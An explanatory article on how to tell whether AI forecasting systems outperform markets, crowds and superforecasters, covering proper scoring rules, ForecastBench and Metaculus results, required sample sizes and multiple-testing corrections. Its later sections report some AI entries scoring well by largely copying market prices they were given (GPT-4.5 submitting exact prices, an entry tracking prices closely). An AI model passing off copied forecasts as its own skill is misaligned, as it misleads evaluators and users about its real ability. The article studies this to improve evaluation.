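# Can AI Systems Tell When They Outperform a Reference Forecaster?

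## Forecasts, scores and reference forecasters

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event whose outcome nobody knows yet. AI systems built on large language models now routinely produce such forecasts, and on some benchmarks they are about as accurate as skilled people. But a person who wants a forecast often has one already. Suppose the question is whether the US Federal Reserve will cut interest rates at its next meeting. The price on a prediction market, an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, implies a 70% chance, while a language model forecasts 55%. The person then has to decide whether to use the model's forecast.

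Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) open *When Do Language Models Add Value?* with this case and reply that knowing which source is more accurate overall does not settle it. The model could have the worse record and still be closer to the truth here, or reflect information that the price lacks. A model with an excellent record could also be wrong to disagree this time. How much weight the 55% deserves depends first on what the 70% is based on.

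### Kinds of reference forecaster

The market in this example is the reference forecaster, the source whose forecast is already available and against which we judge the AI. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents is naturally read as a 70% chance. A market is attractive because, as *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) explains, traders who disagree with the price can profit by moving it, and a minority of well-informed traders can keep it accurate even when many others trade on their preferences.

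Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, tested this on the 2024 US election with trade-level data from Kalshi, a regulated exchange. Kalshi's prices scored better than every poll-based model in the national race, the seven battleground states and nineteen Senate races, although its election traders were 86% male and half were under 30, which critics of such markets had treated as a reason to distrust the prices. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the national race is a single event, the battleground states are hardly independent of it, and a market leaning toward the eventual winner will outscore a model near 50–50 whether or not the lean was justified. The one exception does fit the theory. The model of the polling site FiveThirtyEight beat the market on twenty-four House district contracts, which opened six days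 before the vote and drew under $250,000 in total.

Market prices are corrected only when informed traders take part, and often few do. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, counted 210,608 Kalshi contracts up to the end of 2025, and the median contract had 47 trades. Volume has grown quickly since, but Radde (2026), in *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, traces most of that doubling to sports, which does little to improve the price of a contract on a central bank. Prices also don't fully reflect what traders think. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found that combining market prices with people's self-reported probabilities gave more accurate forecasts than prices alone, so the prices had left out some information.

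A crowd forecast combines people's stated probabilities without trading. An organizer takes the median or a weighted average, and errors in different directions cancel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) estimates that, in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity with 169 experts and skilled forecasters, taking the median improved on individual performance by roughly one standard deviation. Averaging does not remove errors that everyone shares, and its accuracy depends a good deal on the method. In the experiment behind *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of a crowd's forecasts. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) found a statistical tie between team polls and markets when the polls gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good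 track records, and the markets had software that was always ready to trade.

The Good Judgment Project, a team in a US intelligence forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, gave the name "superforecasters" to the top 2% of participants each season. Atanasov and colleagues found that, on 136 questions, small crowds of superforecasters had Brier scores (defined below; lower is better) about 21% lower than crowds of other participants three times as large. However, superforecasters are scarce and expensive, and they can all be wrong about the same question. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%. Domain experts have subject knowledge that generalists lack, but they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate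 on the tournament's short-run questions.

The remaining kind of reference is a statistical model, which may be as simple as a rule that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat either rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. A formula takes little effort to apply and uses the whole historical record, but it only works well where there is enough relevant data. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) generates suitable questions from data series, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over a month's figure. There is almost no such data for predicting whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon offensively in the next ten years.

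### Scoring a probability

A single outcome cannot refute a forecast of 70%, so comparing forecasters takes a scoring rule. The commonest goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried about forecasters who studied the scoring system more closely than the weather and "hedged" accordingly. For a yes/no question the Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. One averages it over questions. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (The 1950 formula adds up the errors on "yes" and on "no" and therefore runs from 0 to 2. Atanasov and colleagues still use it, so figures from different papers can differ by a factor of two. The ForecastBench leaderboard now converts scores to a "Brier Index" on which, as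 Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains, coin-flip guessing earns 50% and the rankings stay the same.)

Why this rule discourages hedging takes two lines of algebra, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out. If the event's true probability is q, a forecast of p has the expected score

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term, q(1 − q), comes from the unpredictability of the event, and no forecast can reduce it. The other term is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes the probability is 60% therefore gets the best expected score only by reporting 60%. A rule with this property is called strictly proper. Absolute error, |p − y|, is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 60% would minimize the expected error by reporting 100%.

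The log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. It differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing confident mistakes more heavily. When an event occurs, forecasts of 10% and 1% get similar Brier scores, 0.81 and 0.98, but log scores of −2.3 and −4.6, and a forecast of 0% gets a log score of minus infinity. A few confident mistakes can therefore determine a ranking by log score.

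Both rules mix two qualities. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. Resolution is the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones. In Brier's own example a forecaster issued ten probabilities of rain and it rained three times. A person who gave 30% on every occasion would have had perfect calibration, no resolution and a score of 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts scored about 0.095. The meteorologist Allan Murphy later made the split exact, as

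Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty,

where uncertainty is the score that a forecaster would get by always quoting the overall frequency of the event. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) draws the practical lesson that a forecast is useful only when its resolution exceeds its calibration error.

In real references, better resolution does not always come with better calibration. Le found that political contracts were by far the worst calibrated of six categories on Kalshi, with an error term of 0.024 when the others were close to zero. They still had the best Brier score, 0.119 compared with 0.185 for sports, because their resolution was more than twice as high. In the study by Atanasov and colleagues, superforecasters' lead over ordinary crowds came entirely from resolution, as their calibration was no better.

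Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix, because anyone with past data can move the probabilities toward or away from 50%. Le estimates that a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before it resolves corresponds to a probability of about 83%. For finance contracts (which include interest rates), the same correction in the final week turns 70 cents into about 71%. A model that outscores a political market just by making this adjustment adds nothing beyond simple arithmetic. Tiwari and colleagues therefore recalibrate the outside forecast before they credit a language model with any improvement.

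### When 55% beats 70%

Write f for the model's forecast, g for the reference's and q for the true probability. The term q(1 − q) appears in both expected scores and drops out when one subtracts them:

expected advantage of f over g = (g − q)² − (f − q)² = (g − f)(g + f − 2q).

If the market's forecast is g = 0.70, the model's is f = 0.55, and the true chance of a rate cut is q = 0.60, the model's advantage is 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075. The model misses by five points and the market by ten. The advantage changes sign where g + f = 2q, which is at q = 0.625, the midpoint of the two forecasts. (Under the log score, the break-even point is about 0.627.) So a person can prefer the model's forecast without believing that the true chance is 55%, as long as they think it is below 62.5%.

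| | Market's Brier score (70%) | Model's Brier score (55%) | Model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fed cuts rates | 0.0900 | 0.2025 | −0.1125 |
| The Fed does not cut | 0.4900 | 0.3025 | +0.1875 |
| Expected, if the true chance is 60% | 0.2500 | 0.2425 | +0.0075 |

The Brier skill score expresses the same gap as a proportion. It is 1 minus the model's score divided by the reference's, which here is 1 − 0.2425/0.2500, or 3%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, though for the Brier version the incentive to hedge shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows. They also warn that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced exactly the same situations. A model that answers easier questions than the market can therefore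 score better without being more skilled.

The table also shows that one result reveals little about which forecaster is better. Either outcome moves the difference in scores by more than ten times the expected advantage. With a true chance of 60%, a cut is the more likely outcome, and the market scores better if it happens. The model will therefore probably get the worse score, even though its expected error is lower.

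Counting wins is a bad way to compare two forecasters because it can reward misreporting. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 60% chance that the Fed will cut rates and can see that the market's forecast is 70%. If it wants only to beat the market on this question, it should announce 71%, which wins whenever the Fed cuts, even though 71% is a worse forecast than 60% by its own beliefs. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) describes a related problem in tournaments that give prizes only to the top ranks, where entrants benefit from taking big risks. The incentive to misreport can be weaker when two forecasters compete on total score. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) finds that both will be approximately truthful if each believes that it could win and is uncertain enough about the result.

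### Four claims about being better

Nobody observes q. A record of resolved questions gives an average of noisy differences like those in the table, and that average is easy to overinterpret.

The plainest reading of "outperform" is that the model's expected error over a whole population of questions is lower than the reference's. The model can still do worse than the reference on a large part of that population. If its expected error is 0.01 lower on eighty questions and 0.03 higher on another twenty, its average advantage is 0.002, but anyone who could recognize the twenty in advance would do better to use the reference's forecast for them.

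Recognizing these cases requires a claim about a kind of question. A model has a local advantage when its expected error is lower than the reference forecaster's on a kind of question that we can identify before the outcome is known. "House contracts with little trading" is such a kind, but "questions the market got wrong" is not, because nobody can identify those questions in advance. A model that is worse on average can still have a local advantage. A local advantage is also the closest we can get to evidence that the model is better on a particular question, because we can't measure q for a single question.

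Tiwari and colleagues distinguish replacement advantage from combination value. Replacement advantage is the error saved by using the model's forecast instead of the reference's, and combination value is the error saved by using the best mixture of the two instead of the reference alone. Combination value can be positive even when replacement advantage is negative, if the model's disagreements with the reference tend to offset the reference's mistakes.

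A further claim is that the model is aware of being better. Comparative self-assessment measures this as the model's stated probability that its forecast will prove more accurate than the reference's. The advantage formula shows why the forecast alone cannot provide that awareness. Anyone who fully believes the model's forecast must set q equal to f, which makes the expected advantage (g − f)², or 0.0225 in the rate-cut case. Setting q equal to g makes it −0.0225. Each forecast, taken at face value, therefore implies that its source is the better one. Determining which is better takes evidence about their errors relative to each other, such as past results on similar questions or signs of thin trading. A rule that somebody else builds around the model could use that evidence without the model reporting anything about itself.

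Even a sound self-assessment is easy to misread. If the model gives a 55% chance that the Fed will cut rates and the reference forecaster gives 70%, the model will prove more accurate exactly when the Fed does not cut. To be consistent, the model should therefore give itself a 45% chance of proving more accurate, even though its own forecast implies that it has the lower (better) expected Brier score.

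## How AI forecasters compare with crowds, markets and professionals overall

Average outperformance is the easiest of these claims to test, because benchmarks and tournaments measure it directly. In late 2026, the best AI systems are about as accurate as top human forecasters in the two main public comparisons, but not clearly ahead in either. One comparison regularly adds new questions but uses an old human baseline. The other, run by Metaculus, collects new human forecasts, but on fewer than 100 questions in each of the two seasons for which Metaculus gives a count.

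### ForecastBench and the July 2026 parity finding

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark on which AI systems give probabilities for future events. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, software collects questions every night and draws new rounds from them on a rolling basis. The answers cannot be in a model's training data because they do not exist when the model makes its forecast.

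The questions come in two types. Dataset questions apply a template to a public data series, such as those from Yahoo! Finance or ACLED, which records conflicts and protests. Market questions come from Manifold, Polymarket, the RAND Forecasting Initiative and Metaculus, although Metaculus combines people's stated probabilities and has no trading. Language models probably have an advantage on dataset questions, which largely involve looking up numbers and computing how often something has happened before. Market questions more often concern one-off events and require judgment.

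The human reference is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. AI systems have answered different questions since then, so differences in raw Brier scores would mostly reflect which questions were easier. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore adjusts each score for question difficulty. Even a small error in this adjustment would distort the measured gap between AI and humans, and the adjustment could easily have become less accurate over two years of new questions.

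Companies and other teams can enter almost any kind of system in the main ranking, including ones that search the web or combine several models. In July 2026 the best AI entry came from the company Cassi AI. Its system breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and filters what it finds. Several models then make forecasts, and another language model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

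The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that entries from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The institute tested the hypothesis that each entry is exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's submissions, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, about 41% of the time.

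So there is no good evidence of a difference between the system and the superforecasters, but that does not establish parity. A system that is somewhat worse than the superforecasters could easily produce a p-value of 0.14 if it had not answered enough questions to reveal the gap. Establishing parity in a strict sense would require a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any gap that matters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the table from the institute's announcement, which still has the superforecasters' median in its top row.

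The results differ by question type. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions by May. In July, seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and includes entries after about ten days. The top three were from a company called Torchcast. On market questions, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters' median. Cassi's was the first named AI entry to do so.

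AI approached the ForecastBench baseline sooner than many people expected. In a survey that the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the baseline by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. AI has not clearly beaten the baseline yet, but within five months of the survey the two were too close to tell from the data which was better.

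The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that its comparison extrapolates from 2024 and becomes less reliable with time, that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that many of the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results fit parity better than outperformance. It planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, which would fix the first problem, but no results had appeared by early December. On November 19, the blogger Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but the ForecastBench evidence he linked to was still the July post.

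### Ten professionals against ten bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same week in its FutureEval tournament series. The human team has ten "Pros", whom Metaculus selects for their record on the platform and for explaining their forecasts clearly. The AI team has the ten best bots, which are automated forecasters built around one or more language models.

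In the spring 2026 season, which ran from January to April, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. The Pros answered 99 of these, which Metaculus had drawn at random from each week's list. Typical questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. Metaculus picked the bot team by its results on the other 198 questions. If it had picked the ten bots with the best scores on the shared questions instead, some would have been chosen because they were lucky on those questions, and the team would have looked better than it was.

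The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had the last hour and a half of that period and could not see the Pros' forecasts or discussion. Each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts for yes/no questions and the average of their probability distributions for numerical questions.

Metaculus compares the teams with a version of the log score. If the event happens, the bot team's head-to-head score on that question is

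100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability),

and if it doesn't happen, the probabilities of "no" take their place. Zero means that the teams did equally well and a negative number means that the Pros did better. Suppose the bots say 55%, the Pros say 60%, and the event occurs. The bots then score 100 × ln(0.55/0.60), or about −8.7. One can also run the formula backwards. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave what happened only about 82% as much probability as the Pros did.

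| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability for what happened, relative to the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 98.8% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 99.7% |

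The Pros won clearly in three of the first four seasons, and as late as the second quarter of 2025 Metaculus found no clear trend in the bots' favor. The bots' improvement since then is much too large to be due to chance. The intervals for that quarter, which had 93 shared questions, and for spring 2026 do not overlap.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on December 1, gives the latest result, a 0.26-point lead for the Pros. The two-sided p-value is 0.935, so the lead is very close to what we would expect from two equally good teams. Together, the lead and p-value imply a standard error of roughly three points, which was used to calculate the interval in the last row of the table. The summer estimate is closer to zero than the spring one but less precise. It is consistent with a five-point advantage for either side, and the change between the two seasons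 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

Individual Pros still do better than individual bots. In spring they would have taken nine of the top ten places in a combined ranking, and in summer they took the top four places and six of the top ten. The teams are level partly because the bots gain from averaging. In spring the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while groups of two to ten bots scored around −2. The Pros may gain less from taking a median because they have already read each other's forecasts and adjusted their own.

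Averaging in more bots helps only if they are good. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the Pros, about as badly as the top-ten team had done in 2024. The claim that "AI now forecasts as well as professionals" therefore holds for a small group of systems selected by their record, but not for the whole field in the same season on the same questions.

Ordinary models with simple prompts did not do as well as the best specialized systems. Metaculus enters its own bots, most of which search the web, put the results into a standard prompt of about thirty lines and combine five forecasts. The best of them in spring, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, came 18th of 173. Bots of this kind regularly finished in the top ten in earlier seasons, so the software that people build around the models has begun to matter more. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are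 only about six months behind the specialized systems, and expects them to match top humans by the end of 2026.

### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots also compete as individuals in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In spring 2026 humans took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). On August 20, with the summer edition still under way, a bot named laertes was first with 661 points, the leading human had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. The fall edition runs until January 1, 2027 (Metaculus, 2026), so it has no final standings.

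These rankings are weaker evidence than FutureEval. With only about fifty questions, luck strongly affects who finishes first, and the top of a leaderboard shows the best results from all the entrants, not how a typical strong bot compares with a typical strong human. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares the Cup to an exhibition match. He had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close. He also points out that top human forecasters already use AI for research. The human reference in a 2026 contest therefore partly reflects AI assistance, and is harder to beat than the unaided forecasters of a few years ago.

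### Good Judgment's objections

The sharpest criticism of the parity finding comes from Good Judgment, the company that employs many of the superforecasters. *Not So Fast* (2026), its response, objects first to the baseline. The superforecasters of July 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in. The company cites a randomized trial in the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently beat individuals.

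This fairly describes what the benchmark leaves out. The median captures the benefit of averaging many people's errors, but not what they would have learned from one another. So the finding applies to one way of using superforecasters, and probably not the best one. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees with Good Judgment about the age of the baseline. The July post puts this caveat first in a list under its own heading, though Good Judgment complains that the institute buried it in a thread on X.

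FutureEval largely answers the objection, because its Pros make new forecasts each season and discuss the questions. In July, Good Judgment cited these tournaments as showing the Pros ahead every time by a large margin, which was accurate when the latest published score was −20.03. Most of that margin was gone in the spring result, published on September 2 in Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The remaining argument is that FutureEval's questions are short-term. The spring questions all resolved by May, so the tournament provides no evidence about forecasts for events several years away.

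A second objection, from Good Judgment, is that some of the market questions are really dataset questions, which a sports database or a climate record can resolve, and have little to do with the new geopolitical situations that its clients ask about. The Forecasting Research Institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The objection is stronger for the temperature question than for the goals question, because being able to look up afterwards who scored more doesn't make the result easy to predict. Still, a score that mixes such questions with geopolitical ones is a poor measure of performance on the questions a government would pay to have answered.

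The third objection, potentially the most damaging, is that some systems may be largely copying the market. ForecastBench gives some systems the current market price along with the question. Because markets are accurate, a system that repeats the price can get an excellent score while contributing almost nothing of its own. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between the forecasts of one model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the prices it received, which means the model was close to repeating them. But that figure is for a single older model, and Good Judgment offers no similar number for Cassi's system or the other leading entries. It says only that nobody has explored the issue. Comparing entries with the prices they saw is a separate and harder test than comparing them with superforecasters.

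New AI systems enter every two weeks, and one superforecaster in the February survey warned that with enough evaluations "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". A single lucky entry would not explain why several systems from different companies have now come close to the mark, but chance could more easily explain which of them ranks first.

Good Judgment supports its case with a *Financial Times* test similar to the rate-cut example. The newspaper compared forecasts by an AI system, the market and superforecasters of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, and took precautions against the AI having already seen the results. The AI did about as well as the market. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the AI wrote before the April 2026 meeting that it had relied heavily on trackers of market prices. An AI that takes its forecast from the market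 will usually be about as accurate as the market and will rarely improve on it.

Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the Fed's rate decisions. In September 2025 they gave a rate cut a 100% probability while the market was in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut. If the market stood at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was better by 0.0064, but it would have been worse by 0.15 if the Fed had held rates. The Fed has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so even a two-year record is short.

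The organizations in this debate have a commercial interest in its outcome. Good Judgment sells forecasts by its professional superforecasters to governments, nonprofits and companies, and software that did the same job for a few dollars would threaten that business. Cassi AI, Torchcast, xAI and Google DeepMind are also companies, and a high place on a public leaderboard is good advertising. Metaculus lists its Pro forecasters among its services. The numbers may still be right, but these interests are a reason to give more weight to results from tournaments where the organizer fixed the rules in advance and hid each side's forecasts from the other, as in FutureEval, than to any organization's account of how its own clients have fared.

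### What an average of zero hides

Two teams can have equal average scores and still make different forecasts, or be right about different things. In the spring season, the Pros scored better than the bots on 64% of the shared questions. Metaculus notes that the averages were nearly equal because many of the bots' wins were larger. If the Pros had won by 10 points on average, for example, the bots would have needed to win by about 14 on the remaining 36% to finish at −1.25. The bots scored better than the Pros on numerical questions and worse on the others, though the samples are small.

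Two bot teams could both score exactly zero against the Pros, one by giving the same forecasts as the Pros on every question and the other by scoring 20 points better on half the questions and 20 points worse on the other half. No tournament result would distinguish them. Someone who already has the Pros' forecasts would gain nothing from the first team, but could gain an average of 10 points per question by using the second team's forecasts only on the half where it does better. That gain would be half the size of the largest gap in the FutureEval series. It is possible only if the questions in that half share something visible beforehand, such as the subject, the type of data available or the time until the question resolves.

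## Telling real outperformance from luck, copying and leakage

A model can score better than the reference forecaster on a group of questions without having a local advantage there. It may have been lucky, copied other people's forecasts, seen the outcomes, or had more recent news than the reference. Outperformance is genuine only if all four explanations are ruled out, the last by comparing the model with a reference forecast of the same date. Ruling out one does not rule out the others. A short live tournament, for example, prevents outcomes from leaking, but luck can still have a large effect on the scores.

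### How many questions it takes

In the rate-cut example, either outcome moved the difference in scores by more than ten times the expected advantage. Averaging over n independent questions reduces this noise to σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the difference from one question to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true edge δ with the usual 5% test, the edge must be about 2.8 times the noise (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the 80%). Solving for n gives

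n = (2.8 × σ ÷ δ)².

Suppose the true chance is 20% on each of a long series of unrelated questions. The reference always forecasts 25% and the model always forecasts 20%. The model's expected advantage is 0.05², or 0.0025, per question. It scores 0.0225 better when the event does not happen and 0.0775 worse when it does, so the standard deviation of the difference is 0.04. Reliably showing that the model is better therefore takes (2.8 × 0.04 ÷ 0.0025)², or about 2,000, questions, even though its forecasts are exactly right. This is consistent with a rule of thumb from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research agents, that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions.

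Verifying the same edge for a model that abstains on nine questions out of ten requires posing about 20,000 questions. ForecastBench poses 250 market questions every two weeks, so that would take about three years, plus the time for the questions to resolve. A model that chooses well which questions to answer needs far fewer, because the number required falls with the square of the edge. If its edge on the questions it answers is 0.0075 and the spread stays the same, about 220 answers are enough, which means posing about 2,200 questions.

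All of this assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about the same few months of history rarely are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a system that makes forecasts in September 2024 about politics and the economy in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the US presidential election in November. A careful forecaster would average over both results, but a reckless one could assume one result and, about half the time, appear highly skilled on hundreds of questions at once. A standard significance test would count those successes as separate evidence, although they are closer to a single lucky guess.

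Even milder correlation increases the number of questions needed. If questions come in groups of ten and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the test needs 2.8 times as many questions, or 5,600 instead of 2,000. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that no single event can decide the result. They don't know whether current models make such bets, since the models' forecasts are not very consistent with one another. Whether or not they do, the leader's score is likely to overstate its skill when many systems compete.

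### Testing 527 forecasters against the market

On August 11, 2026, ForecastBench had 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested each of them against the market price. If all 527 were exactly as accurate as the market, about 13 would still appear better in a test that each had a 2.5% chance of passing by luck.

Dominus is a pseudonym, so the analysis has to be judged by its method. It uses public data and published code, and its central step comes from ForecastBench itself. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the Forecasting Research Institute's account of its scoring by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, explains that ForecastBench measures the difficulty of a market question by the market's Brier score. Subtracting this from a forecaster's Brier score gives an adjusted score, which is zero for a forecaster who submits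 the market price and negative for one who beats the market. The leaderboard therefore already contains a test against the market, although it doesn't mark the zero point. The arithmetic also checks out, since putting Dominus's figures for the superforecasters into the Brier Index formula gives their published score of 75.6.

For each entry, Dominus resampled its questions 2,000 times to see how much the average score could vary by chance. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better. Two were significantly better before the correction. Cassi's system had an edge of 0.0220 (95% confidence interval 0.0055 to 0.0403, p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median had an edge of 0.0173 (95% confidence interval 0.0016 to 0.0354, p = 0.017).

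The correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is meant to limit false discoveries to 5% of all discoveries. With 527 tests, a lone winner needs a p-value below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001, and Cassi's is about forty times too large. However, 2,000 resamples cannot produce a p-value below 0.0005, so no lone winner could have passed. The test's design therefore partly explains why no entry was found to beat the market, though Cassi would have failed with any number of resamples.

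The finding also depends on correcting for winners and losers separately. In a pooled test with two-sided p-values, both leaders would pass, because adding two false winners to more than 400 real losers barely raises the overall share of false results. Separate correction is the right choice when the question is whether anyone beats the market.

Dominus also gives a simpler argument. Of the 527 entries, 437 are clearly worse than the market before any correction. The other 90 might be equal to it. About two of those 90 would be expected to pass the significance threshold by chance, and two did. If the 90 were independent and none had an edge, the best of them would still have a 30% chance of reaching a p-value of 0.004.

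### Two tests named in advance

Dominus nevertheless reports the results for Cassi and the superforecasters without correction, because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is sound in principle, since the correction accounts for searching through 527 entries for a winner, and testing one hypothesis chosen beforehand involves no such search.

This works for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since July 2024, before any of their questions resolved, and would have kept that role whatever their score. It works less well for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute named Cassi in July because it led the leaderboard, and the August data include the questions that put it there. The choice came before Dominus's test but after many of the outcomes. A clean test would use only the forecasts Cassi submitted after the July announcement.

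The superforecasters' result has a different weakness, its small sample of 57 questions. Their confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.065 per question, more than in the worked example. With that spread, we can reliably detect only an edge of 0.024 or more with 57 questions, and we would need about 5,300 to verify an edge of 0.0025. The 39 superforecasters also made all of these forecasts on a single day, so the outcomes may be correlated. Their score probably reflects a real edge over the market, but the size of that edge is very uncertain.

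The superforecasters had a different set of questions from the AI entries, which could also have distorted the comparison, because the average entry does better relative to the market when the price is close to 50%. Dominus reweighted the superforecasters' questions to match the full pool, and the superforecasters' edge rose only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

### What copying the price earns

Entrants see a market price that is typically ten days old when their forecasts are due, but ForecastBench scores the forecasts against the price on the due date. Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying either price.

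| Forecast | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own simple models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The ten-day-old price, copied | 70.9 |
| The due-date price, copied | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models do little better than a constant forecast of 50% when they aren't shown the price. Showing it to them raises their scores by about 16 points, but they would score higher still if they repeated the price unchanged, so on average their adjustments make the forecast worse.

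The table also shows a problem with Dominus's headline that 442 entries did worse than the price they were given. The test compared them with the due-date price, which nobody had been given. Someone who copied the ten-day-old price that entrants were given would have had a Brier score about 0.0076 worse than the due-date price, so some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the price they were given. By a fairer count, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, or 75%, score no higher than the copied ten-day-old price. The institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price because entrants have tools and can look it up. That is reasonable for a competition, but it makes the test harder than the headline suggests.

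The index is a poor guide to change over time. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they made their forecasts in 2024 and those forecasts cannot have become worse. The index depends on the average difficulty of all market questions, which rose by 37% over those months. The rise doesn't alter the ranking on any given day, so it cannot explain why Cassi is ahead.

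### Copying without being caught

A model can copy human forecasts even if it isn't given a market price. Paleka and colleagues point out that these forecasts can reach it through its training data or search results. One of their examples is a question on the prediction platform Manifold about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. If a model reads those forecasts and then matches the crowd's accuracy, comparing it with the crowd is circular.

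Copying can also make a model look better than its rivals. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 was the best language model on ForecastBench's market questions, ahead of several newer models, but its forecasts nearly repeated the market prices it received. Bastani and colleagues found that it had submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

Copying is hard to prove from the forecasts alone. "Red-lizard", an anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard, is within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. That is suspicious but not conclusive, because about half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster will often land close to those. A high correlation with the market price doesn't rule out real skill either. A system with a good deferral rule could repeat the price on 95% of questions and depart from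 it only where it has good reason to.

Paleka and colleagues propose that benchmarks measure a system's edge over the human crowd, which would make it unnecessary to detect copying. A benchmark can then show the system the crowd's forecast openly, because a system that only copies it has an edge of zero. ForecastBench's adjusted score for market questions works this way.

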